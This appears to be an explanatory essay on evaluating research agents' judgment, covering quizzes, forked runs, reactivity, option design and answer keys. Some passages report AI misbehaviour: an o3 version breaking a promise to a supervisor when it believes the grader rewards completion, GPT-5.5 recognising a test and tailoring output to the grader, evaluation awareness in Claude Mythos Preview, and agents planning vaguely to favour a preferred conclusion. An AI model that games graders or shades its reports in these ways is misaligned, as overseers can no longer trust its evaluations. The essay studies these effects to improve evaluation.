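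| How the agent chose among the 15 versions | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reading them | 0.711 |
| By reading them after pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 |

The last row is a ceiling that no real agent could reach, since the clock counted only the time spent running the winner. Reading closed about 42% of the gap between random choice and this ceiling, and pilot experiments closed about 70%. Both versions took roughly 15 hours to match the score that random choice reached in 24. The advantage on individual runs was modest. A run with either version had about a 59% chance of beating a run without one on the same task, and the lower ends of the confidence intervals were barely above 50%. Foster and colleagues tested one agent, built on one language model, on one set of tasks, so the gains might differ elsewhere.

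The preference model doesn't have to be very accurate to help. In a quiz on 1,000 pairs of past solutions, three leading models picked the better one between 65% and 67% of the time by reading alone. If every comparison in a tournament were right 65% of the time, the best of 15 candidates would have to win about four rounds and would survive with probability

$$0.65^4 \approx 0.18$$

A random pick finds it about 7% of the time. The tournament would still miss the best candidate in most rounds, but the one it chose would usually be better than average. Foster and colleagues measure this with what they call the selection advantage,

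$$A = s_c - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

where $s_c$ is the score of the chosen candidate and the second term is the average score of all $N$ candidates. Random choice has an expected advantage of zero. Runs with a larger selection advantage also tended to finish with better results, with a correlation of 0.55. That is more support than most quizzes have for the claim that good choices lead to good projects. To calculate $A$, however, an evaluator has to run the rejected candidates too.

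Accuracy alone can mislead because it leaves out how long a choice takes. Pilot experiments raised accuracy on the quiz to 78.5% with a five-minute limit and to 84% with a four-hour limit. The four-hour version would score higher on the quiz, but a single choice would take a sixth of the 24-hour budget. The fair comparison is with an agent that picks at random and uses the time saved to run more candidates. The 24-hour test makes that comparison for pilot experiments because their time counts toward the limit. It doesn't count the time the language model spends thinking, but Foster and colleagues estimate that including it would lower the reading version's score only from 0.711 to 0.708.

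### Judging what a model could do

An evaluator may also want to know what a model could do in a better setup. Suppose the agent in the invented case of the two-point gain recommends more seeds when asked but otherwise starts writing up. Its owner could add a short program that asks the question before every write-up and makes the agent follow its own answer. The agent would then rerun the experiment without any retraining of the model. Better tools or a more capable executor could have the same effect. A company that assessed the model's danger only from its undisturbed runs could underestimate what someone else would get it to do a month later.

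Foster and colleagues' experiment gives this argument some support. They used the same language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to write the candidates and to choose between them, so the improvement from 0.684 to 0.711 came from having the model write more candidates and compare them. The model already had judgment that the ordinary agent wasn't using.

But anyone who claims that a model has unused potential has to demonstrate it. A good quiz answer doesn't show how much better the projects would go if someone acted on it, and the gain in this case was fairly small. The evaluator can test the claim by giving the agent's stated choices to another executor, or by making the agent carry them out, and comparing the results with those from randomly chosen steps. If the results are no better, the good answers had little practical value in that setup.

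A capable executor can't make up for poor choices. In Kanke's study, every model had the same executors, but about three in five proposals from the four larger models were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models.

How much proof to demand before acting should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a model that might be dangerous describes good choices, that is reason enough to run the expensive test, because a false alarm wastes some money while a missed danger could do serious harm. If a seller promises that an agent has untapped ability, a customer can wait for a demonstration.

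### When a plan should not count

A plan deserves no credit if nobody who might receive it can carry it out. Recommending a hundred seeds per method for the two-point gain would be excellent if the project's budget covered them, but useless if it covered only six. The evaluator should therefore state in the question the budget, the tools and who will carry out the plan, and have someone attempt at least a sample of the plans. Agents can meet such limits. In Kanke's study, 412 of 415 proposed experiments finished within the 45-minute limit and produced a result.

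Vague plans are harder to catch because they can sound wise. "Investigate whether the gain is robust" fits almost any later action and any result. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes how vagueness can help an agent reach a conclusion it has a reason to favor. When a stated belief added to the prompt gave agents a reason to support a particular hypothesis, one agent planned less explicitly, which left it fewer stated criteria to break. Its numerical estimates hardly changed, but its written conclusions almost always supported the hypothesis.

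A useful plan names the result that would change the agent's conclusion. Kanke required each proposal to include a measurement and a threshold, fixed before the experiment ran. An evaluator should require such a threshold but shouldn't reward the agent for passing it, because the agent can choose an easy one. In one case, four proposals tested the same idea. The three that set the threshold at a difference of 5 points passed and the one that set it at 8 points failed, although all three reviewers read all four results as support for the idea.

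If an agent will work unattended, its main score has to come from the choices it goes on to make, however good its plans are. The same applies when a person is nominally in charge but approves whatever the agent has already started.

| Use | Fitting score | Needed supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to people | Quality of stated choices, including advice the agent volunteers | Several framings of the question, and a trial of how users' projects turn out |
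| Choosing which candidate to run | Stated choices, scored by how far the chosen candidates beat the average | Final results against random choice on the same total budget |
| Assessing risk or potential | Stated choices, as a reason to investigate further | A demonstration with better tools or another executor |
| Unattended work | Continued choices | A quiz on a separate fork, to help explain bad actions |

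## Asking the agent without changing its choice

A quiz can mislead even if its answers are marked correctly, because the evaluator may pick unusual moments to ask about and the question may change what the agent would have chosen. Both problems affect the next-step test that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), one of the few published quizzes on real research work.

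### Anthropic's next-step test

The test covers 129 detours, moments when a researcher's choice sent a session off course before it recovered. Anthropic took them from sessions between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. A copy of Claude that knew how each session had ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's next step to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64%. With only 129 detours, the 95% confidence interval for the 64% figure is about 56% to 72%.

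Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This checked whether the judge, a copy of Claude, simply preferred Claude's ideas, since it would then have preferred them here too. The result also shows how much the score depends on which moments the evaluator selects.

Suppose that 64% and 20% both held for one model, and that every decision point was either a detour or a strong move. If detours make up a share $d$ of decision points, the model beats the human overall only if

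$$0.64\,d + 0.20\,(1-d) > 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d > \frac{0.30}{0.44} \approx 0.68$$

Researchers would have to go off course at more than 68% of their decision points, which is hard to believe of a working research team. At Opus 4.5's 51%, the threshold would be about 97%. These figures are rough, because sampling error alone could put the 68% anywhere from about half to 86%, and the 20% describes the models in general, not Mythos Preview.

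Even a model with no better judgment than the researcher would score well on detours. Suppose both pick a good step 70% of the time, independently of each other, and the judge flips a coin when their steps are equally good. The model then wins 85% of the time where the researcher chose badly, 35% where the researcher chose well, and exactly 50% over all decision points. So part of a high score on detours comes from looking only at points where the researcher went wrong.

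Anthropic acknowledges that the test is not a like-for-like comparison with humans, and uses the human choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models. That use is more reasonable, but selection can distort it too. A model that tends to propose something other than the obvious next step will score higher on the detours and lower on the strong moves. This tendency could in principle explain some of the rise from 51% to 64%. Separate results on the strong moves for every model would show whether it did.

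The test also compares the researcher's action with the model's answer. The session records what came of the researcher's step, but nobody ran the step the model described, so the judge had to weigh a known detour against a plan whose bugs and dead ends had no chance to appear. The model also knew from the question that a decision was due, which the researcher, deep in a session, may not have noticed. A fairer test would stop researchers at the same moments and ask them too, or let the model carry on from there and compare what each of them did.

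### Which moments to ask about

An evaluator can avoid most of this selection by picking decision points without looking at what happened next. Someone who sees the trajectory only up to each step marks the decision points, and the evaluator samples from them at random. If the evaluator samples extra detours because they are rare, the results need to be weighted by how common each kind of decision point is. For example, if detours make up 20% of decision points, win rates of 64% at detours and 20% elsewhere would combine to about 29%.

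The sample should also include moments from late in the run, because judgment may get worse as a project goes on. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) studied logs from an agent that repeatedly modifies the code behind published machine-learning papers and keeps the changes that improve the measured result. They built 366 pairs of proposed changes from 39 tasks and asked three language models to pick the better change in each pair without seeing either result. Because models tend to favor the first option, they showed each pair in both orders and counted a verdict only if the model picked the same change both times.

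When few earlier changes had succeeded, 82.8% of these verdicts were right. Once three or more successful changes were in place, only 56.9% were, not far above chance. Yet the share of pairs on which the models gave a consistent verdict rose from 76% to 85%. Ji and Ding call this the confidence cliff.

The cliff doesn't mean that a long-running agent's judgment is bound to collapse. In this condition the models saw the two proposals and the current state of the project, but no record of what the agent had already tried. Adding that record helped, and its form made a large difference:

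| History shown to the models | Correct verdicts late in the run |
|---|---|
| None | 56.9% |
| Full list of past changes and results | 70.8% |
| The model's own reflections on past attempts | 74.1% |
| A summary written by a language model | 80.9% |
| Only the most similar past attempts, with their results | 83.5% |

Ji and Ding also caution that late decisions may be harder for other reasons, since nobody assigned decisions to early or late points at random. In the logs, 70% of changes in the first two rounds helped, compared with only 43% from the sixth round on.

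An evaluator who quizzes the agent on a tidy summary instead of its long, messy trajectory may get better answers than the agent could give from its own context. The summary would save money, but the score would then describe a better-informed agent than the one doing the research. If the quiz is meant to measure the agent's judgment during the run, the agent should answer from the same messages and files it would have had without the quiz.

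### How a question changes the choice

Measuring something can change it, an effect social scientists call reactivity. A quiz signals to the agent that a decision is due, and it also makes the agent deliberate when it otherwise might not have. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a choice can shift during deliberation. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, find its way through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. The model reasoned in writing before each move. The researchers cut this reasoning off at many points and made the model name a move immediately.

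The model gave the move it would eventually make an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. On average, its preferred move changed six times before it settled, and some of those changes were to a worse move. Choosing a direction in a grid is far simpler than choosing an experiment, but the lesson is fairly general. An agent's answer to a quiz depends on how much it reasons first. If the agent writes two pages before answering a quiz and a single sentence before its usual next step, the evaluator is comparing a considered choice with a quick one. Recording the length of the reasoning in both cases would at least reveal the mismatch.

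If the question and answer stay in the context, they can also make the agent less likely to change its choice. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models a two-option question about a city's latitude, then let them change their answer. In some trials the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Averaged over several kinds of advice, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see the original and 13.1% when it could. When it could see its answer and got no new information, it never changed its mind.

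An answer may even create the choice it reports. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was told to choose secretly from ten numbered options. The model had not necessarily chosen one at that stage, but once it named an option, its later preferences followed that option in about 99% of continuations. A research agent's choices are probably more settled, because it has evidence to go on, whereas picking a number from ten is arbitrary. Still, an agent that says "rerun with more seeds" may be forming that plan as it answers.

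Some of the effect may not depend on the question's content. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tracked four emotional states, such as interest and focus, in the internal activations of eight models during conversations. Asking a model to rate one of these states moved their measure of it by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with its value after the user's ordinary next message. A question about the length of the model's previous reply moved it just as far. A shift in activations may not change a research decision, and these models had at most 27 billion parameters. But the result is a good reason to compare a quiz with an irrelevant question as well as with no question.

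### When the agent suspects a test

A quiz can also show the agent that it is being graded. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's testing), Anthropic looked for this awareness in 2026 with a tool that turns the model's internal activations into short plain-language descriptions. The company searched these descriptions for signs that the model thought it was in an evaluation.

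In staged safety tests, 7.6% of the model's turns showed evaluation awareness, and a further 9.4% were ambiguous. The model usually didn't mention this, so an evaluator who read only its messages would have missed most cases. In 465 transcripts of real work with Claude Code, only about 0.3% of turns showed awareness. The comparison overstates the effect of artificiality alone, because the staged tests included threats of shutdown and other dramatic situations that ordinary coding lacks. A research quiz would probably fall between the two.

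Anthropic then tested whether this awareness mattered by suppressing the related activations in an early version of the model. Misbehavior rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception and power-seeking changed little. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models which mention being in a test behave much as they otherwise would. That finding may not apply to unspoken awareness, which was more common in Mythos Preview. Neither result is about research decisions.

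A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters more if the model tries to please whoever grades it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents claimed the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

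| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

An agent like the late version might give whichever answer it expects the examiner to reward. For the two-point gain, it could easily guess "rerun with more seeds." The researchers trained the belief into the model because, if the prompt states a grader's preference, the model may recognize a test. In one transcript they selected as an example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and submitted code in the style that users preferred.

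Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may think about graders during any long task that resembles its training, even if nobody quizzes it. An undisturbed fork therefore avoids the suspicion that the quiz adds, but not any suspicion the model already had.

Evaluators can make a quiz look less like a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, and why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons were surface features, such as multiple-choice formatting and stiff wording. In models with about 12 billion parameters or more, that share fell to about 60%, and more of the reasons concerned the situation as a whole. Rewriting the prompts that the models had confidently labeled as tests changed the label on 48% of them.

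A question in the user's usual tone is therefore better than one that reads like an exam. But frontier models are much larger than the ones tested and will probably draw more on context, so a casual "what's next?" from a user who has been silent for ten hours may still look odd. Singh and Chaudhary also asked their models whether each prompt was a test, so the study can't show how often the models would have considered that possibility unprompted.

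### "What will you do?" and "What is best?"

An agent could reasonably give different answers when asked what is best and when asked what it will do, and both could be accurate. The agent in the invented run might say that it should rerun the experiment but that it will draft the results section, because its instructions call for a paper.

Asking "What is best?" fits the claim that the agent can tell which step is better. It invites the agent to set aside its habits and instructions and give advice. Asking "What will you do?" is closer to the claim about what the agent does when left alone, but the agent may be bad at predicting its own behavior. Anthropic asked models what they would do next, but in sessions they were never going to continue, so their answers were in effect advice.

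An evaluator who wants both answers should ask for them on separate forks. On a single fork, an agent that has just called the rerun best has a reason to say it will run it. If the two answers differ across many forks, the agent probably sees the better step but expects something else to determine what it does, and the evaluator can look for the cause in its instructions.

The wording may also affect how much the question changes later behavior. Asking people about a behavior makes them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behavior effect. In one experiment, 26% of students who had answered a question about their intention to exercise reported exercising two months later, against 14% of those who had not. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of the effect and found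 an average of 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after a correction for missing studies with weaker results. The average was 0.29 for questions that asked people to predict their behavior and 0.12 for questions about their intentions, but this difference could be due to chance.

Later evidence is weaker. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomized trials and found an effect of only 0.06. In the six trials that had registered a plan in advance, the estimate was −0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.04. By a standard conversion, an effect of 0.24 would raise the share of people who do something from 30% to about 40%, while an effect of 0.06 would raise it to only about 32%.

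So the research on people doesn't justify assuming that a quiz will change what an agent does, but it does suggest when a change is more likely. Wood and colleagues found larger effects when the behavior was socially desirable, when the study took place in a laboratory, and when less time passed between the question and the behavior. A research quiz combines all three, since it asks about a virtue (checking one's results) in an artificial setting, just before the agent acts. And while a person may forget a questionnaire after filling it in, a language model reads the question again each time it chooses a step, unless someone removes it from the context.

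### Asking on a fork and discarding it

The simplest protection is the one in the invented example. The evaluator questions the agent in one fork, closes that fork after the answer, and records the agent's choice in another fork, where it continues without being questioned. Researchers already do something similar in other experiments. Martorell and Bianchi kept their questions and the answers out of the later conversation, and Okcu and colleagues collected the model's reports about the grid in separate passes.

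A discarded fork protects the action but not the answer, which still comes from an agent that has just received a question. To find out how much the question matters, the evaluator can restore many copies of the run at the same decision point and assign each at random to one of three arms:

- **No question:** the agent continues undisturbed.
- **Irrelevant question:** the agent answers something of similar length and tone that has no bearing on the choice, such as which file it edited last, and then continues.
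- **Quiz:** the agent says what it would do next, and then continues with the question and its answer still in the context.

The evaluator records what each copy does next. The difference in behavior between copies given the quiz and copies given no question is the total reactivity. The copies given the irrelevant question show how much of that difference comes from the interruption alone. The evaluator should leave the quizzed copies out of the agent's action score, because they are only there to measure the disturbance.

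Suppose that in the invented case, with 100 copies in each arm, 30 of the unquizzed copies rerun the experiment with more seeds, compared with 55 of the quizzed ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$0.55 - 0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{100}} \approx 0.25 \pm 0.13$$

The quiz raised the rate of reruns by 25 points (about 12 to 38). If 35 copies rerun after the irrelevant question, the interruption accounts for about 5 of those points (−8 to 18) and the content of the quiz for the other 20 (6 to 34). The content clearly matters in this example, but 100 copies are too few to tell whether the interruption does.

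The same data help explain why the agent's answers differ from its actions. If 80 of the 100 quizzed copies answered that they would rerun, that is 50 points above the rate at which undisturbed copies reran. Comparing the answers with what the quizzed copies went on to do cuts the gap to 25 points. The other 25 points come from the quiz changing what the agent did. An evaluator without the quiz arm could easily read all 50 points as a failure to act on a judgment the agent already had.

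Reactivity can also distort a comparison between agents. If a second agent reruns in 50% of undisturbed copies and 55% of quizzed ones, the two agents look identical after a quiz, although the second is far better when left alone. Medical researchers guard against such distortion with the Solomon four-group design, which *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* includes in its advice on trials. They randomly assign participants to receive the treatment or not, and to complete an initial assessment or not, then check whether the assessment changes the apparent effect of the treatment. An evaluator comparing two agents, or two sets of instructions, can do the same by running each with and without the quiz.

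The copies need to run only until they reveal their next choice, which takes much less compute than finishing the project. But detecting a small effect still takes many copies. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, the evaluator needs about 470 copies per arm, compared with about 77 for a rise from 30% to 55%. The copies should also come from several decision points, because a question might improve the choice at one point and worsen it at another. The average effect could then be near zero even though the question had changed many decisions.

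No published experiment appears to have run these three arms on research agents, so nobody knows how reactive such agents are. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a similar experiment on an agent that answers factual questions by searching for evidence. At the third step of each run, they added either nothing, an instruction to commit to a strategy, or neutral filler of the same length. They ran each of 100 questions ten times under each condition and measured how much the number of steps varied between runs, as a fraction of the average number of steps.

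| Added at step three | Variation in the number of steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral filler | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation in the number of steps by 28% compared with the filler. Compared with the undisturbed agent, the reduction was about 15% and not statistically significant after correction. Runs with filler varied more than undisturbed runs, so using the filler as the only control would have exaggerated the instruction's effect. This supports using both controls. But the added text was an instruction rather than a question, and variation in the number of steps is weak evidence of whether the agent chose well.

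*Rehearse* has evidence from actual research loops. Ji and Ding had an agent improve the training code for a small language model across 100 experiments. When the agent proposed several changes each time and ran the one it had listed first, the final improvement averaged 6.9%. When a language model compared the proposals and the loop ran the winner, the improvement averaged 8.4%. An explicit comparison can therefore lead a loop to run better experiments. However, each average comes from only five runs, and the loop had to run the winner, so the result can't show what an agent would do if it answered a question and was free to ignore its answer.

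An evaluator with access to a model's probabilities can avoid asking it a question that might change its choice. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) compared agents by the probabilities they assign to the actions in a shared set of recorded trajectories, without new runs by the agents being tested. At a research decision point, the evaluator could similarly compare the model's probabilities for the command that launches a rerun and the one that opens a draft. But many companies don't release these probabilities, and for a model that reasons before it acts, they depend on where in the reasoning the evaluator measures them. In the grid experiment, an early measurement would have given the model's eventual move a probability of only about a third.

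## Choosing the options the agent is offered

An option set gives the agent information it may not have had. In the invented case of the two-point gain, the list "rerun with more seeds, tune the new method, write up the result" suggests the rerun to an agent that might never have thought of it. The list can also leave out what the agent might have done, such as checking whether test questions had leaked into the training data, so that it has to pick something else. If the rerun is the longest option, or the only one that mentions evidence, the agent can find the right answer without judging the project.

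Anthropic's next-step test avoids these problems because its question is open-ended, and in Kanke's study the agents write their own options. In several other tests of research judgment, the agent chooses from a list, usually of two options.

### Recognizing a good step and thinking of one

A quiz that lists the options tests only whether an agent recognizes the best one, so it can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose one agent thinks of the rerun 60% of the time and chooses it 90% of the time once it has the idea. It will score 90% on the quiz but answer an open question well in only 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of cases. A second agent that always thinks of the rerun and chooses it 70% of the time will score 70% on both, so the quiz will rank it below the first agent even though it would do better in practice.

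Cognitive scientists have long distinguished recall, such as remembering a name, from recognition, such as picking the name from a list. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives two further reasons why judging can be easier than producing. For many mathematical problems, checking a solution takes less work than finding one. People can also admire Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it, and language models sometimes prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. Similarly, a research agent might recognize a clever experiment that it couldn't have devised. The comparison with checking a mathematical solution is weaker, because nobody can verify at the decision point that an experiment will be useful.

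*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, gives direct evidence of the gap. The researchers used models' low-scoring free-form answers as wrong options in multiple-choice questions. All the reasoning models rejected their own wrong answers, and the researchers decided not to use multiple choice. Historical questions differ greatly from research decisions, though, and I know of no equally direct test on research agents.

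Hard decisions also stay hard when the agent chooses from a list. Pan and colleagues gave 14 models two options at each decision point. The models averaged 62% on questions where a decisive fact was already visible, but 21% where the deciding evidence appeared only after further work. An answer counted only if the model gave it with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

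### Clues in the options

The model that wrote those questions had strict instructions to match the two options in length, detail and tone, and to avoid words such as "correctly" or "better". Even so, in one group of software questions, four other models that saw only the two options, and nothing of the project, picked the right one 76% to 86% of the time. Pan and colleagues discarded every question that all four got right, which cut the total from 1,809 to 729. A check of the answer key reduced it further to 502. On the questions that remained in that group, the same four models scored between 35% and 64%.

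One question, from a project to solve programming problems with GPT-3.5, was discarded because anyone could reject the worse option without reading the trajectory. That option was to hard-code the answers to three known problems and return nothing for the rest.

The filter removes some decisions in which the good step is recognizable from a short description because it is plainly good practice. Agents face such decisions in real runs too, so removing them makes the test harder than the work it came from. An evaluator should therefore report scores both with and without the filter.

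An option's resemblance to the project can also reveal that it is the expected answer. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) took 19 recent machine-learning papers and paired directions that each paper's authors recommended with directions from similar papers. A language model rewrote all the directions in one style, and the two in each pair had similar lengths. Eight models then read each project's goal and main results and chose which of the two directions the project should take next.

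In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was closer to the project description on an automatic measure of text similarity. Always picking the closer option would therefore have matched the authors' choice 80% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the best model. Trehan and Chopra show that the models often rejected the closer option, so they weren't simply following similarity. But a score that such a crude rule can beat is weak evidence of judgment. The authors' direction also isn't necessarily the best one, so the study reports agreement rather than accuracy.

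### Who decides which option is better

An option set needs an answer key, and experienced researchers often disagree about the right answers. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write three AI safety research proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and said how confident they were.

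Baig and colleagues checked how often these preferences matched those of the researchers in the other pair:

| Judgments used | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

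Discussion by itself raised agreement only among judgments that researchers held with strong confidence, and the 83% figure is based on only 18 pairs. In a language model's analysis of the transcripts, 17% of disagreements came from someone misreading a proposal, which a conversation can fix. Another 23% were attributed to different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalize.

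The final benchmark uses strong-confidence judgments with a gap of at least two points, and it includes pairs of proposals written for different questions. No proposal appears more than ten times. This leaves 92 pairs, on which Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the key 77% of the time. The estimate could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs they dropped to enforce the limit of ten.

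Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, with 60% at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. Chance is 50%, so the share of the distance from chance to the human figure that it covered, and the standard error of its score, are

$$\frac{60-50}{77-50} \approx 0.37, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.05$$

With a standard error of 5 points, the 95% interval for Fable 5's accuracy runs from about 50% to 70%. The true value of the 37% figure could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 75%, even if the human figure were exact. Fable 5 also had the best score of many models, and if 19 models had guessed independently, the top score would have averaged about 60%. Real models make related mistakes, so they have fewer independent chances at a lucky score, but the result is still weak evidence of skill.

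The filters make the answer key more reliable by leaving out close calls. The score therefore covers only pairs where a confident researcher saw a large difference, and an agent's hardest decisions may be quite different from those.

The text shown with the options also affects scores. On the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't. Five leading models scored an average of 17 points higher when the question was hidden. The models were instructed not to judge proposals by how well they answered the question, but in their explanations they often did.

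### The order of the options

Trehan and Chopra first offered three options. GPT-5.2 Pro picked the last option in 62 of 105 answers, although it matched the authors' choice in only 18. When the researchers moved the authors' direction from first place to last, Qwen3 Max's agreement with it rose from 26% to 69%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 43% to 71%. They then switched to two options and showed every pair in both orders.

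Across the eight models, between 12.5% and 28.7% of choices still changed with the order. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Authors' direction in both orders | Other direction in both orders | Choice changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |

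Trehan and Chopra compare the first column with 25%, the score of a model that flips a coin each time. This baseline is low, because a model with firm but arbitrary preferences would never change its answer and would agree with the authors half the time. Comparing the first two columns is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the authors on 54 pairs and disagreed on 12, a clear preference, while Llama 4 Maverick's split of 36 to 28 could easily be chance.

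An agent's answers can change even when the options stay in the same order. In Baig and colleagues' study, reversing the proposals moved Qwen3.7-Max's stated probabilities by 25 points on average, but asking again in the same order moved them by 16. An evaluator needs both measurements to tell order effects from ordinary randomness.

Some corrections for order bias need the model's probabilities for each option. For models that return only text, *GYROval* (2026) concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy. With four options, four rotations put each option in each position once. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions tend to put the right answer in certain positions, so a program should choose the starting order.

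### Which answers to allow

Mahajan and colleagues found that letting models answer "equal preference" or "depends" could bring their stated values much closer to their choices in dilemmas, or make the relationship disappear. This happened because the researchers left neutral replies out when they built the rankings.

Every model gave neutral replies to abstract questions at least 48% of the time. Removing the neutral replies left the firmer preferences, which predicted forced choices better. In the dilemmas, some models were neutral almost every time, so too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. The near-zero correlations for the dilemmas may be due more to missing data than to inconsistent models.

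The permitted answers changed which models looked consistent. When every question forced a choice, more capable models were no more consistent than others (the rank correlation between capability and consistency was −0.2 across 16 models). When the abstract questions allowed neutral replies, the correlation was 0.58.

A research quiz should therefore let the agent call two steps equally good, and the evaluator should report how often it does so. People use such an option when they have it. In Trehan and Chopra's pilot, the ten participants declined to choose in 13 of 108 responses, six times because the options didn't make sense to them.

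"None of these" is also worth adding, but models may not choose it when they should. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on lists with no correct choice except "none of the above". The models chose it for 93% to 100% of lists filled with random choices, but for only 7% to 37% of lists of plausible wrong choices in one dataset of court cases. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), models that answer questions about videos stayed almost as confident after the right answer was removed, and gave "none of the above" very little probability.

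An agent that rarely picks "none of these" might still have chosen something that wasn't listed. To test this, the evaluator can remove the option that matches the answer the agent gave when asked without options, and see whether it then picks "none of these". The position of "none of these" should rotate along with the other options. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the position of the options alone determined whether the model answered or abstained on 7.8% of questions.

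### Building the set from open answers

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by finding out what agents would suggest before writing the list:

1. Ask an open question at each decision point, on several forks, and close those forks afterwards.
2. Group the answers that describe the same step, and add steps that agents took in undisturbed runs. Pan and colleagues build their options from recorded attempts in this way.
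3. Write the options in parallel wording, and check whether a model can pick the right one without seeing the project.
4. Add "none of these", and ask any agent that picks it what it would do instead.
5. Rotate the order, with a separate fork for each rotation.
6. Collect new open answers and report coverage, the share of them that match an option on the list.

The answers in the last step have to be new, because a list will always fit the answers it came from. If the quiz compares several agents, the evaluator should draw on open answers from all of them, since a list based on one agent's ideas would favor that agent, and should report coverage for each. The evaluator can add a good option that no agent proposed, but should mark it, because it tests only whether an agent recognizes a good option.

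Suppose an evaluator has written option sets for 100 decision points and collects one new open answer at each. At 40 of them, the agent names a step that isn't on the list. The quiz results then apply only to the other 60 decisions. At the 40, a forced choice shows which listed step the agent prefers, but not whether its own idea was better or worse.

If the agent chooses well at 80% of the 60 covered points, and would have done so without the list, the share $P$ of all its choices that are good lies between

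$$0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.48 + 0.4 = 0.88$$

The evaluator can't assume that the missing 40 answers resemble the rest, since an answer may be missing because it was unusually clever or bad. Having experts mark some of them by hand narrows the range. If the experts approve of 10 in a random sample of 20, the estimate becomes 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68%, though it is still rough with so few marks.

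### When a fixed set is better

All this takes work, and a fixed list has advantages. Every model gets the same choice, a program can mark the answers, and the evaluator can reuse the test on later models. Marks for open answers may shift whenever the evaluator changes the judge.

*Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach furthest. It defines 24 types of research decision and tests ten, each with a fixed answer format. One type is whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon a direction. A program generates the 2,000 cases and sets the right answers by rule. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost an estimated tenth of a cent per decision, counting only the text it generated.

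Marking answers against a key can be inexpensive and consistent even when the key is wrong. A small model trained on these rules matched the key 89.4% of the time, compared with 36.4% for DeepSeek's much more general model. But in an earlier version of the test, another model's independent answers matched the key in only 15 of 60 cases, about as often as random answers would. The small model may therefore have learned the rules without learning much about research.

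The cost advantage of a fixed list of options is also shrinking. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), recent language models can mark open answers cheaply and well when given a reference answer. Research decisions often have several good answers and no agreed reference, so a fixed list still saves more on marking them.

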